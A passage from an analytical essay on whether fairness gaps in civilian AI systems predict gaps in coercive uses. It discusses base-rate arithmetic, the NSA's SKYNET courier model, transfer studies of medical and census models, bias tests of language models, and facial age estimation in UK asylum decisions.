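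A higher threshold also changes the disparity. Suppose innocent people's scores follow a bell curve of the same width in both groups, but group B's curve sits slightly higher, so the system wrongly flags 1 percent of group A and 2 percent of group B. If the agency raises the threshold until the system wrongly flags only 0.01 percent of group A, the rate in group B will be about 0.03 percent. The gap shrinks from 1 point to 0.02 points, but group B's rate rises from twice group A's to nearly three times. A gap measured at a bank's threshold therefore poorly predicts the gap at a stricter one, and the same problem arises when police choose a threshold for face searches.

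A commander's threshold may depend instead on how much harm he accepts. Yee mentions a standard of "near certainty" for identifying the people whom American drones strike. If that meant 95 percent of flags had to be correct, a system that catches 90 percent of true cases could have a false positive rate of up to 1.2 percent at the bank, but only about 5 in a million at a base rate of 1 in 10,000. At that same base rate, a commander who accepted one wrong flag for every correct one could allow 90 in a million.

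Public opinion may not force the threshold up. Wernick and colleagues surveyed 1,550 adults in Finland and estimated that they would accept a false positive rate of 14.7 percent in air travel and 9.7 percent in sea travel. High trust in the Finnish authorities may partly explain this tolerance. The researchers also wonder how well people can account for privacy harms to others.

### SKYNET

The US National Security Agency (NSA) used a programme called SKYNET to search Pakistani phone records for al-Qaida couriers. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from agency slides of June 2012, which Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept published as *SKYNET* (2015). Starting from the phones of seven known couriers, the analysts looked for other people who used phones in similar ways. They computed 80 features of calls and travel and scanned about 55 million phones.

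To test a model, they hid one courier at a time, trained the model on the other six and on random Pakistani phones, and checked whether it found the hidden one. They reported the false positive rate at a threshold that missed half of the couriers. Comparing each phone with the average courier gave rates of 20 to 43 percent. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, lowered the rate to 0.18 percent. Adding phone numbers from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier" lowered it further, to 0.008 percent.

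Hosni and Vulpiani remark in *Forecasting in Light of Big Data* (2017) that a false positive rate of 0.008 percent would be exceptionally good for a spam filter. Across 55 million phones, that rate produces 4,400 wrong flags, and a rate of 0.18 percent produces 99,000. The slides contain no estimate of how many couriers there were. If there were 100, the better model would catch 50, and about one flag in 90 would be right. Half of its flags would be right only if there were 8,800 couriers in Pakistan.

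The analysts also examined the top of the ranking, where an agency with limited staff would look first. In the error table of the ACLU's copy of the same slides, *SKYNET Courier Detection via Machine Learning*, 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones were already "tasked", meaning that the agency had marked them for surveillance. A random 500 would have included fewer than one on average. The other 479 high-scoring phones had no such confirmation.

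Among phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the analysts attributed the highest-scoring one to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden twice. As Hosni and Vulpiani note, he was certainly "linked" to al-Qaida in one sense, and phone records probably cannot distinguish that kind of link from the kind the analysts were looking for.

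The best-known criticism came from Patrick Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, in Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016). He said the agency's assessment was "completely bullshit" if it had tested the model on its training records. The analysts did hide each courier in turn, so this does not apply to the couriers, but it is unclear whether they used separate sets of random phones for training and testing. Ball made a milder criticism in SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?*, and it is harder to answer. He said the algorithm was good, but the training data were too few and unrepresentative, and the validation was inadequate. Catching three or four of seven couriers is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 10 to 90 percent. The analysts had also filtered the extra phone numbers for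 "interesting" travel patterns, so the model may partly have learned the analysts' assumptions about how couriers travel.

SKYNET's output has not been shown to have led to anyone's death. Yee writes that the United States used it for drone strikes, but neither set of published slides shows this. The second set, The Intercept's *SKYNET* documents, lists the courier models among several automated analyses, with a separate step for triage. Yee also calls the base rate high, but it must have been tiny, which makes the criticism stronger.

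The slides don't break down error rates by group, so SKYNET is evidence about the effect of a low base rate, not about unequal treatment. They do hint that the false alarms would fall on people who travel like couriers for work. A civilian audit by race or sex would not have tested for errors against that group.

### When a prior lead helps

Defenders of such systems can reply that analysts seldom search a whole population without a lead, such as a tip or a warrant, and that a lead raises the base rate. The arithmetic partly supports this reply. In the opening example, a flag multiplies the odds that a person is dangerous by 90 in group A and by 45 in group B. Flags are therefore right more often than wrong once the base rate exceeds about 1.1 percent in group A and 2.2 percent in group B. Card fraud is already near the lower of these thresholds, since Schneier estimates that thieves misuse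 about 1 percent of cards each year.

If a lead raises the base rate to 1 in 100, 48 percent of flags are correct in group A and 31 percent in group B. At 1 in 10, the figures are 91 and 83 percent. The gap in predictive value, which was under half a point in the blind search, is 16 points at 1 in 100 and 8 points at 1 in 10. So a lead removes most of the false alarms and makes the disparity visible again.

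Most published results from German passenger screening come from matching passengers against police databases, so they show what screening can do when it starts from leads. Staff confirmed about 90,000 of the 207,409 hits in 2024, or 43 percent. According to heise online's *BKA*, 67,059 of the cases they passed on concerned objects, and there is no data on what followed. If the remaining 23,000 or so concerned people, nearly half led to a measure such as a search or a refusal of entry, and 1,525 led to an arrest. Match quality also matters. In 2022, staff confirmed only 20 percent of 441,608 hits, according to earlier Bundestag figures.

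The reply fails where the system is used to produce the lead. SKYNET scanned every phone in its pool without following calls from known suspects. EU passenger screening also uses profiles. The European Commission intends them to find people "not known to the law enforcement authorities", according to Verfassungsblog's *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (2023). Yee makes a similar distinction and would allow such models at most for identifying particular individuals, never for picking possible terrorists out of a general class.

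A lead must also contain information that the score does not already use. If analysts list people who often travel to Peshawar and then apply a model that looks for frequent travel, the innocent people on the list will resemble couriers, and the false positive rate will be far above 1 percent. If that rate were 30 percent and the base rate 1 in 100, only 3 percent of flags would be correct.

Finally, the leads may be worse for one group. Suppose informants denounce members of group B on weaker evidence, so that 10 percent of the leads in group A are sound but only 2 percent in group B. With the same software as before, 91 percent of flags would be right in group A and 48 percent in group B. Most of that gap would come from the informants, and engineers could not remove that part by equalizing the software's error rates.

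## Experiments that moved one model to new data or a new task

The calculations so far change one part of the data and hold the rest fixed, whereas experiments can show what happens to a gap between groups when everything changes at once. Researchers train a model, measure the gap on data similar to its training data, and then measure it again on people from somewhere else or on another task. This is the most direct test of whether fairness failures in one use predict failures in another. However, nearly all of these experiments involve only civilian uses, and many test a small change, such as from one hospital to another.

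### Chest X-rays at outside hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, one for each combination of four tasks, four ways of grouping patients, six training methods, twelve settings of the training parameters and three random starts. The tasks were to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, or "no finding" (an apparently healthy patient). They grouped patients by age, by race, by sex, or by sex and race together.

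The study compared groups on the error that would leave a sick patient untreated. This is a false negative for a disease label but a false positive for "no finding", because the model has declared a sick patient healthy. In the Boston data, the gaps in error rates between patients over 80 and those under 40 reached 30 percentage points.

Yang and colleagues then tested the models on images from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. These collections differed a great deal from Boston's. A collapsed lung appeared in 3.4 percent of the Boston images, 0.7 percent of those from Hanoi and 28.4 percent of one collection from Maryland.

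Accuracy carried over well, but fairness did so only sometimes. In all 16 combinations of task and patient grouping, models that were more accurate in Boston tended to be more accurate elsewhere. For detecting fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, the correlation between a model's fairness gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere was 0.98. For detecting a collapsed lung, with patients grouped by sex and race combined, it was -0.50, so the models that looked fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Five of the 16 fairness correlations were negative, and three more were positive but below 0.5.

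Even when the correlation between models' gaps in two places is 0.98, the gaps can differ greatly in size. If three models had gaps of 2, 5 and 8 points in Boston and 12, 15 and 18 points elsewhere, the correlation would be perfect even though every gap had grown by 10 points. A buyer can use the correlation to choose from a large set of models, but people who argue from a civilian failure usually want to know what will happen to a single system's gap.

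Yang and colleagues also followed single models. One that they trained on the Californian images to recognise "no finding" had a gap of only 0.1 points between the sexes there. On the Boston images the gap was 3.2 points, and the model wrongly declared women healthy more often than men. Its false positive rate had risen by 3.9 points for women and by 0.8 for men. The general rule is simple bookkeeping:

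new gap = old gap + (change in one group's error rate − change in the other's)

A system that is fair in its original setting therefore stays fair in a new one only if its performance drops equally for every group, and no test in the original setting can establish that.

Two features of the design make the result harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues set a separate threshold for each dataset, at the point that maximised a common measure of accuracy. That point depends on the base rate, so some gaps may have changed because the threshold moved. They also pooled the outside collections to compute the correlations. Patients over 80 made up 23 percent of the Spanish images but under 1 percent of the two Maryland collections, so a gap between age groups could partly reflect differences between hospitals. An agency that bought such a model and used it at many sites would have both problems.

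Newer work suggests that the threshold deserves much of the attention. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models on patients from two American hospitals that record race. Within each hospital, no model differed significantly between race groups in how well it ranked images with a disease above images without it. When all groups shared one threshold, however, false positive rates differed significantly in 107 of the models at one hospital, with a median gap of 12 percentage points, and in 54 at the other, with a median gap of 6.

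The pattern persisted when Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the part of the model that turns an image into numbers with one that had random weights. The replacement had learned nothing from any image, so the gap can hardly depend on a flaw in one vendor's software. The patients, the labels and the threshold are likelier sources. If they are the cause, an agency that switched to a rival product but kept its training records and threshold might still have the gap.

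### Models that encode less about the patient

A neural network built only to find disease can often infer a patient's age, sex and race from an X-ray. It may then use this information as a shortcut, for example by lowering its estimate of disease because the patient looks young. Yang and colleagues measured how much of this information each model retained. They froze the part of the model that condenses an image into a list of numbers, and trained a simple classifier to guess the patient's group from those numbers. On the Boston data, models for which the classifier guessed more accurately also tended to have larger gaps between groups, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 in the five cases reported.

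They then asked which model a hospital should choose if it can test only on Boston data but will use the model elsewhere. Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and patient grouping, they compared eight selection rules with the choice someone would make after seeing the outside results. Choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston, the obvious rule, did worse than choosing the model whose numbers were least useful for predicting the patient's group. The training method that worked best on outside data trains the model against a second network that tries to predict the group.

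This is one of the few findings in this literature that would help a buyer, who could ask the vendor how much a model encodes about a person's group as well as how large its fairness gap is. But the finding is an average over chest X-ray tasks, and the measurement can miss demographic information. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, a 2026 study of chest X-ray models, removed all the demographic information that a linear classifier could use, and more flexible classifiers still recovered some of it. Yang and colleagues also used a linear classifier, so a low reading may mean that the information is harder to find rather than gone.

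*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) warns that removing demographic information can create new bias. Its X-ray experiment used the same altered mix of patients for training and testing, so its result does not contradict those from outside hospitals. Some tasks also need demographic information. Yang and colleagues mention breast cancer, where sex is a causal factor. A face matcher could hardly ignore apparent age and sex, because they help to tell two people apart.

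### When the gap moves to another group

Schrouff and colleagues (2022) trained a model to recognise 26 common skin conditions from photographs, using cases from 17 American sites. They counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three guesses. On further American cases, accuracy differed by at most 1.05 percentage points between age groups, so an auditor could reasonably have passed the model as fair. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the difference was 12.86 points.

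The Colombian patients were somewhat older and had a different mix of conditions. Their images also differed, and for at least one condition older women had more photographs per case. Chance may also have contributed. Lotfinia and colleagues point out that the measured gap between the best and worst of several groups is above zero even for a model that is equally accurate for all of them, because each group's accuracy is only an estimate. The Colombian cases included only 128 women over 65. But the American test had about as many cases in total and a gap of only 1 point, so I don't expect chance to explain most of the difference between the two tests.

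In a second experiment, Schrouff and colleagues used intensive care records from one Boston hospital. They trained a model on the general units to predict from a patient's first 24 hours whether the stay would exceed three days, then tested it on the two cardiac units. The model under-served patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units and over-served them in the cardiac units, even though the largest gap in accuracy between age groups was about 7 points in both settings. Someone who knew only the size of that gap would have missed the reversal. The gap between the sexes grew from 1 point to 2.7.

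They also adjusted the model's outputs to equalise error rates between age groups in the general units, which cut the accuracy gap there from 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units, the adjusted model had an accuracy gap of 11.4 points, and its equalized odds gap had risen from 5 points to 16. The hospital would have done better there with the original model. The data differed in several ways at once between the two kinds of unit, largely because patients come to them for different reasons, and the model was not given those reasons.

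### Moves between states, years and styles of picture

In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) used American census data to test many more moves than a comparison of two hospitals or two kinds of ward allows. They trained models in one state to predict who earned more than $50,000 and tested them in the other 49. The demographic parity gap between racial groups could widen or narrow, accuracy could rise or fall, and the results in the home state gave little indication of which would happen. A model adjusted to predict high incomes equally often for both groups in its home state could fail to do so in another.

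Moving a model to a later year did much less harm than moving it to a new place. A model trained on data from 2014 lost a little accuracy by 2018, while its demographic parity gap barely changed. Ding and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, but it fits Chen and colleagues' finding that census years differ mainly in the labels. A change in the labels alone lowers accuracy but doesn't change the demographic parity gap. Gaps in error rates do depend on the labels, so they may not be as stable over time. Moving models to new places has remained a problem since 2021, as Taturyan and colleagues' 2026 results show.

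How the label is defined can also make a gap between groups appear or disappear. More than 300 fairness papers had used a 1994 census dataset with the same $50,000 cut-off. Only about 12 percent of Black people and 11 percent of women in it earned that much, so a model could be right about most of them by predicting a low income every time. A standard model was 85 percent accurate overall, but 91.4 percent for Black people and 92.7 percent for women. When Ding and colleagues moved the cut-off, the accuracy and the gaps changed substantially. A border agency makes a similar choice when it decides whether leaving a day late counts as overstaying a visa.

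More data did not narrow the gap either. The difference in true positive rate between White and Black people was 11.5 points in the 1994 dataset, which covered about 50,000 people, and 14.8 points in a 2018 dataset of 1.6 million. Ding and colleagues contrast this with tasks such as image recognition, where the right answer can in principle be found and better data can push everyone's error rate towards zero. Nobody can predict a person's income from a census form with certainty, so some errors will remain and some group will bear more of them. By that reasoning, extra data should reduce errors more for a face matcher than for a score that predicts visa overstays.

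Even for images, the data have to resemble what the system will process. In *Face4FairShifts*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) assembled 100,000 images of faces in four styles: photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained models on three styles to tell whether a person was elderly, and tested them on the fourth. All six methods in their main comparison were meant to stay fair under such changes, but the average equalized odds gap was still 13 to 15 points between men and women, and 15 to 18 points between Black people and others.

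Cartoons are unlike the images border agencies screen, so these numbers are weak evidence of the size of a gap at a checkpoint. They are better evidence about the remedies, which left large gaps when the change was drastic. Someone reasoning from one use to another would most want to know whether the same group fared worse in each of the four styles, but an average over the styles can't show that.

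### Whether a bias test predicts what a language model does

A company and an army can use the same language model for different work, so both the data and the task may change. Developers often test such a model with short questions about stereotypes and report the score as if it described the model in general. Researchers have checked several times whether these scores predict bias in an application.

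The early work concerned word embeddings, an older technology that represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words with similar uses have similar lists. One popular test measured whether male words were closer than female words to words about careers. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, raised and lowered this bias in embeddings, used them to build applications that detected hate speech or worked out whom a pronoun referred to, and measured the applications' bias. Across hundreds of models in English and Spanish, bias in the embeddings correlated fairly well with bias in the applications in a handful of conditions, but in most conditions there was no correlation or a negative one.

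Later studies explained part of this. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined a case in which an internal measure of bias had correlated strongly with bias in applications. The earlier researchers had computed both on the same dataset, and the correlation disappeared when the internal measure was computed on a different one. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) built the internal test from the same words as the application test. The correlation became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed near zero for hate speech. So a bias test can predict bias in an application if the two are closely matched, but close matching is not always enough.

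Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, asked the same question about chatbots. They compared three of the usual short tests with three realistic tasks. They call the short tests "trick tests" because researchers design them to provoke a stereotype and few users would ask such questions. One measured whether a model was more likely to continue a phrase such as "accountant is" with a male or a female word. The realistic tasks were writing a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have a certain job, describing an imaginary user of a product, and writing an exercise for people learning English.

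In one study, the middle of three sizes of the Llama 2 model was the least biased on every trick test. It was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons on realistic tasks, where a random guess would have been right three times on average. Results also differed between the realistic tasks, which is a bigger problem for predicting bias from one use to another. If bias in bedtime stories does not predict bias in English exercises, it is a poor guide to bias in intelligence summaries. The study covered only seven models, now long out of date, and only stereotypes about gender and jobs.

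Results for current models are similar. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight of them with Chilean surnames, some of which signal membership of the elite. Each model first divided 100 points among levels of social status, such as the prestige of a person's university, given only the surname. Seven models gave elite surnames significantly more high-status points than common ones, by 7 to 62 points. The models then scored applicants for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid whose files were identical except for the name. For five models, the effect of an elite surname was negligible by a standard fixed in advance, and none of the other three showed a clear preference.

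The model with the strongest association, Gemini 3.6 Flash, showed practically no effect in its decisions. Across the eight models, the correlation between association and effect on decisions was 0.20, but with so few models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about -0.6 to 0.8, so the study cannot rule out a strong link. Its better evidence is the five models that showed the stereotype in their associations but not in their decisions.

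That reassurance may not extend to decisions made on little evidence. Abdullah X gave the models four relevant facts about each applicant, and it notes that a weak association could still sway a decision when there is little information. An analyst who asks a model about a stranger's phone number may have almost no other information to give it.

The format of the decision also affects bias. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés containing small details that hint at a person's background but are irrelevant to the job. The models treated candidates less equally when they scored 41 résumés for a shortlist than when they compared two at a time, and asking them to give reasons tended to increase the bias. This supports Vohra and Ravikiran's warning about question formats, and may help to explain why the results of the 2026 hiring audits differed so much.

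### Advice on the use of force

In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested language models directly on military questions. They wrote 400 scenarios about crises, interventions, agreements and alliances, and swapped the countries in them to produce more than 66,000 questions. A model might be given a border dispute and asked whether the country should accept the existing treaty or occupy the area.

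Of the seven models tested, all from 2024, three (Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B) recommended force to the United States and the United Kingdom more than half the time when the only options were to use force or not. No model recommended it that often to China, Russia or India. The pattern stayed much the same when Jensen and colleagues kept only the scenarios that all five countries shared. As in hiring, the answers changed with the format. When a threat of force was a third option, Gemini mostly chose the threat.

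This is evidence that a country's name can change a model's advice about war, but not yet evidence of a fairness failure. Jensen and colleagues stress that their scenarios have no correct answers. A model might recommend a blockade to the United States but not to India, and the difference could be reasonable if it reflects an assumption that the United States has a stronger navy. The main comparison also varies the country that receives the advice. A test for unfair targeting would keep that country fixed and vary the country, or the people, that the force would be used against. Jensen and colleagues leave the analysis of particular pairs of countries to future work.

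The benchmark has no civilian tasks, so it cannot show whether a model's bias in hiring predicts its bias in a crisis. To test that, researchers would need to give the same models both kinds of task, vary the same nationalities in each, and check whether the models that rate Pakistani job applicants lower, for instance, also recommend force against Pakistan more readily. They would need many more than seven or eight models for a usable correlation. They would also need military questions with defensible answers, such as whether a described person is a lawful target, so that a difference between nationalities would count as an error.

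### What the same design would need at a border or in a war

The medical and census experiments were possible because the researchers had correct answers to check the model against in both settings. An agency could obtain these for identity checks by photographing volunteers whose identities it knows, at the crossing and during the hours when people use it. An army can stage trials of target recognition with vehicles and people whose status the testers know, although volunteers have less reason to hide than soldiers in a war.

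Risk scores and target lists are much harder to test because an agency learns the truth mainly about the people it chose to act on, a problem researchers call selective labels. After an air strike, it may not learn the truth even about them. Researchers could then compare only how often a system flags each group.

The civilian experiments show that a system's fairness can change with its setting, even between two wards of one hospital. They do not show how often a gap would appear, grow or reverse in a coercive use. Yang and colleagues chose their X-ray tasks partly because earlier models had shown substantial gaps on them, so "five out of 16" should not be used as a rate for border software.

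A model that is fair at one hospital can be unfair at another, which is a good reason not to trust a clean civilian audit to hold on a battlefield. It is an equally good reason not to predict a particular military failure from a civilian one, because a gap between groups that can appear when a model is moved can also shrink or affect a different group. It is also hard to judge how much two settings differ from their names alone. The difference between a bank and an airport gate may matter less for a face matcher than the difference between two hospitals does for an X-ray model.

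These studies also measure only the model's output. A doctor would normally look at the X-ray as well, and an officer is supposed to check a proposed target. If officers check proposals about one group less carefully, a system with equal error rates could still lead to unequal deaths. An experiment could test for this by giving officers target proposals that differ only in the person's apparent nationality, and recording how long they spend reviewing each one and how often they reject it.

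## Facial age estimation, from shops to asylum decisions

Facial age estimation software guesses a person's age from a photograph of their face. Companies sell it to keep minors from buying alcohol or seeing adult websites, and the UK plans to use it from 2027 on asylum seekers who say they are children. Because testers have run the same products on several kinds of photograph, age estimation is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on whether fairness failures in a civilian use carry over to a coercive one.

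According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, facial age estimation software captures an image, converts the face into a list of numbers, and passes them to a model trained on faces of known ages. Unlike face recognition, it doesn't identify anyone. Instagram, PlayStation and OnlyFans already use it, and supermarkets have tried it at self-checkouts.

### The challenge age

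Estimates are often wrong by two or three years, so a shop that may sell only to adults sets a *challenge age* above 18, commonly 25. Customers with an estimated age of 25 or over can buy, and everyone else has to show identification. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) describes how the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests these products. NIST counts a false positive when someone under the legal age gets an estimate at or above the challenge age, and a false negative when someone over the legal age gets an estimate below it.

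Raising the challenge age reduces false positives but requires more adults to show identification. In the August 2025 update of NIST's results, raising it from 22 to 31 cut one product's false positive rate from 3.0 to 0.1 percent but increased the share of adults who would have to show identification from 7.7 to 26.4 percent. The product came from Cognitec, a German company that later won the British asylum contract.

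At the British border, officers currently treat someone whose age is in doubt as an adult only if two of them independently judge that the person looks and behaves "significantly over 18". They refer everyone else whose age is in doubt to a local authority as a child, often for a fuller assessment. *Facial age estimation* (2026), a guide from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, describes software that would give officers an extra age estimate to consider. The guide compares the officers' margin above 18 to a shop's challenge age but does not specify the margin in years.

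| | Shop or adult website | Asylum decision, if officers follow the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Child judged adult | Child gets alcohol or adult content | Child loses protection |
| Adult judged child | Adult shows identification | Adult may be housed with children |
| Who gains by deceiving the software | Minors who look older | Adults who look younger |

In both settings, a high challenge age guards against mistaking a child for an adult. (The Home Office calls this error a "false reject", because officers are rejecting a claim to be a child, while NIST calls it a false positive.) A 16-year-old who passes for an adult in a shop can buy what he wanted, but at the border he may be sent to adult accommodation and detained, and he loses the right to have a responsible adult at his interview (Jha, 2026, *Classified Before Heard*).

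Mistaking an adult for a child is also more serious in asylum decisions than in shops. An adult in a shop can show a driving licence, but an asylum seeker without papers cannot, and an adult placed among children may endanger them. The Home Office therefore has a reason to keep the threshold low that a shop lacks. In November 2025 it promised that AI would "root out illegal migrants gaming the system by posing as children", according to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation. Lowering the threshold to catch more of those adults will also misjudge more children as adults.

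### The leaked Home Office test

Lighthouse Reports obtained an internal Home Office report from April 2025. The ministry had tested seven algorithms on 2.5 million images, most of them from visas and residence permits. A subset showed asylum seekers, and about 500 people had photographs from their first encounter with officials, when officers usually raise doubts about age. Those photographs were "routinely worse" in quality than pictures of the same people taken months later.

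Most of the results concern the best-performing supplier, which may or may not have been Cognitec. Its software tended to overestimate the age of minors, and on average it estimated 17-year-olds to be over 18. It was less accurate for women and girls. The average error for Sub-Saharan African males was double that for other groups, and for Sub-Saharan African girls under 18 it was 4.6 years, large enough for a 14-year-old to be classed as an adult.

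We cannot tell from an average error how many girls the software would classify as adults. Hanaoka and colleagues warn against using average error for threshold decisions because it doesn't count large overestimates separately. The Home Office also suspected that trauma and hard journeys make people look older, but could not separate this effect from the effect of bad photographs. The distinction hardly matters for an officer meeting a small boat, since the software would have to handle both.

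The software's errors are largest for sub-Saharan Africans, who are also the group it would process most. They were the largest group of asylum seekers whose age officials questioned in 2025, while Europeans made up less than 2 percent.

### One product, different photographs

NIST (2026) published results for a newer Cognitec algorithm, submitted that April. One set of test images comes from interviews at American immigration offices, with proper lighting and plain backgrounds. Another comes from border crossings, where officers point a webcam at travellers who are often poorly lit or at an angle to the camera. Lighthouse Reports extracted the numbers behind NIST's charts and found that the algorithm judged more than a third of the 16-year-olds in the office photographs, and more than two thirds of those in the border photographs, to be over 18.

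The disparity between regions of birth persisted across the image sets. The system judged more than half of West African 16-year-olds to be adults, compared with less than a quarter of East European ones. Lighthouse Reports attributes this finding to all four of NIST's sets, but according to the 2025 description of the sets, the police mugshots include no one under 17 and the visa photographs all come from consulates in Mexico. So the finding presumably rests mainly on the office and border photographs.

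This is the best evidence here that fairness failures in civilian age checks predict failures at the border. The *Age Assurance Data Access Study*, a UK government study of civilian age checks, finds bias by skin tone and ethnicity and traces it to gaps in the available data. Someone who expected African children to fare worse at the border for that reason would have been right about both Cognitec's system and the system in the Home Office's test.

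But the worst-off group still depends on the product. For 17-year-olds in office photographs, with a challenge age of 25, 29 of the 33 algorithms in NIST's 2025 update had their highest false positive rate in an African group. An algorithm from Dermalog was an exception, passing 31 percent of East European girls as 25 or older but only 7 percent of West African girls. Neurotechnology's first algorithm passed 84 percent of West African boys and 36 percent of East Asian boys. In its next version, nine months later, the figures were 10 and 37 percent, so the worst errors had moved from West African to East Asian boys.

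The disparity between the sexes did not persist, as Cognitec's 2026 system misjudged girls more often than boys in the office photographs but boys more often than girls in the border photographs. This can happen when worse photographs raise both error rates but raise the boys' rate more, as they did with the 2025 version. With a challenge age of 25, that version passed 0.5 percent of boys and 1.4 percent of girls aged 14 to 17 in the office photographs, but 5.1 percent of boys and 5.0 percent of girls in the border photographs.

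Reversals like this were uncommon. In the 2025 update, 25 of the 33 algorithms did worse on girls in both sets of photographs, three did worse on boys in both, and five did worse on girls in one set and on boys in the other. The largest reversal was in an algorithm from Youverse, which passed 2.6 percent of boys and 5.1 percent of girls in office photographs, but 24.8 percent of boys and 14.3 percent of girls in border photographs. The Home Office writes in its guide that NIST found error rates "almost always higher for female faces". That is true of most products, but apparently not of the one the Home Office bought when it was tested on the photographs most like the Home Office's own.

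Cognitec's supporters have also inferred good performance in one setting from good performance in another. Cognitec's *News, Announcements and Events* (2025) announced the best average ranking across both sexes and all six regions in NIST's tests. Silicon Trust's *Cognitec's age estimation technology achieves top ranking in NIST benchmark* (2025) concluded that this accuracy made the product particularly valuable to border agencies. But a good average rank can hide a large gap between groups. Even in good photographs, the same version of the software passed 9 percent of 17-year-old West African girls as 25 or older, compared with 0.6 percent of East European girls. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, points out that rankings also change with the threshold, the demographics and the image resolution.

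### What a higher challenge age does to the disparity

Raising the challenge age reduces the number of children whom the software takes for adults, but it made the relative disparity worse in Cognitec's 2026 system. Lighthouse Reports found that West African 16-year-olds were more than twice as likely as East European ones to be misjudged with a threshold of 18, and more than ten times as likely with a threshold of 24.

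A stricter threshold can narrow a gap in points while widening the ratio, and here a constant bias of about two years is enough to do so. Suppose the estimates for 16-year-olds follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 2.5 years, centred on 18.1 for West Africans and 16.2 for East Europeans. These invented figures give results close to the real ones:

| Threshold | West African children judged adult | East European children judged adult | Ratio | Difference |
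|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 52% | 24% | 2.2 | 28 points |
| 24 | 0.9% | 0.09% | 10 | 0.8 points |

Both groups benefit from the higher threshold, and the West African children benefit more, since it spares 51 in every 100 of them compared with 24 in every 100 East Europeans. It would be odd to reject the remedy because the ratio rose. The ratio is still useful to know, because it means that the remaining errors will fall almost entirely on children from a few countries, and an agency that watches only its overall error rate would miss this. (Real errors do not fall away as fast as a bell curve suggests. The 2025 version put 6 percent of West African 16-year-old girls at 25 or over in office photographs.)

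The remedy creates a harder problem for the Home Office because it also affects young adults. With a challenge age of 25, the 2025 version put about nine in ten 19- and 20-year-olds below the threshold. In a shop they would show identification, but at the border the estimate would support treating them as children. A threshold that protects children well would therefore identify few of the adults the software is supposed to catch.

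### What the image sets leave out

NIST's four sets of photographs come from American visa offices, police stations, immigration offices and border posts, and none come from shops or small boats. The comparison therefore tests a change in picture quality more than a move from civilian to coercive use. NIST also does not test retries, although online age checks may let a customer try again with a better picture. It does not test disguises or cosmetics either, which different people have reason to use in the two settings.

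The travellers in NIST's data also differ from asylum seekers. They were cooperating with an officer at an ordinary border crossing, and probably few had just crossed the Channel in a small boat. NIST's East African group covers five countries but not Eritrea, and none of its six regions covers the Middle East.

How cases are selected may matter even more. NIST measures errors on all the 16-year-olds in its photographs, while British officers would use the software only when they already doubt that someone is a child. These children probably look old for their age, and software that estimates age from appearance is likely to misjudge many of the same children as the officers. If so, its error rate would be higher in disputed cases than in NIST's border photographs at the same threshold, and its agreement with an officer would be weak evidence that the officer is right.

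### How often officers are wrong

The software would join a process that already fails often. POST reports that 17 percent of the people whom officers first judged to be adults in the second half of 2025 later turned out to be children. Biometric Update's *From phrenology to performance data, UK immigration age estimation debate intensifies* reports that 755 children were wrongly judged to be adults over the whole year. Jha cites an inspection of 100 decisions from 2023–24. Local authorities later decided the cases of 29 people in that sample whom the Home Office had treated as adults, and found that 22 of them (76 percent) were children. The sample is small, and 76 percent is probably too high for all such decisions because people with a strong case may be more likely to get a second assessment. The 17 percent figure may be too low, since some children never get their case reopened.

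The officers' 17 percent is a share of the people they judged adult, but the software's "more than two thirds" is a false positive rate, so comparing them requires a rough conversion. Officers decided about 6,400 cases in the year to March 2026 and judged 43 percent of the people, or about 2,750, to be adults. If 17 percent of those were children, officers misjudged about 470 children. That would be 11 percent of all the children if everyone officers treated as a child really was one, or 20 percent if half of the people treated as children were adults.

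On these estimates, Cognitec's system would be far worse than the officers with a threshold of 18. It might be better with a challenge age of 25, since the 2025 version misjudged about 5 percent of minors in border photographs, although that figure would be higher among doubtful cases. So the choice of threshold matters at least as much as the choice between a person and a machine.

### Replies from the Home Office and Cognitec

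The Home Office told Lighthouse Reports that the software is an "assistive tool" that does not replace or overrule human judgement, and that officers who are uncertain will always treat a person as a child until a further assessment. This safeguard applies only while an officer remains uncertain, and an estimate of 23 might remove that uncertainty. In Lighthouse Reports' *Asylum by Algorithm*, Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch raises the related worry of automation bias. Jha argues that the "assistive" label also takes the tool outside most rules for high-risk AI.

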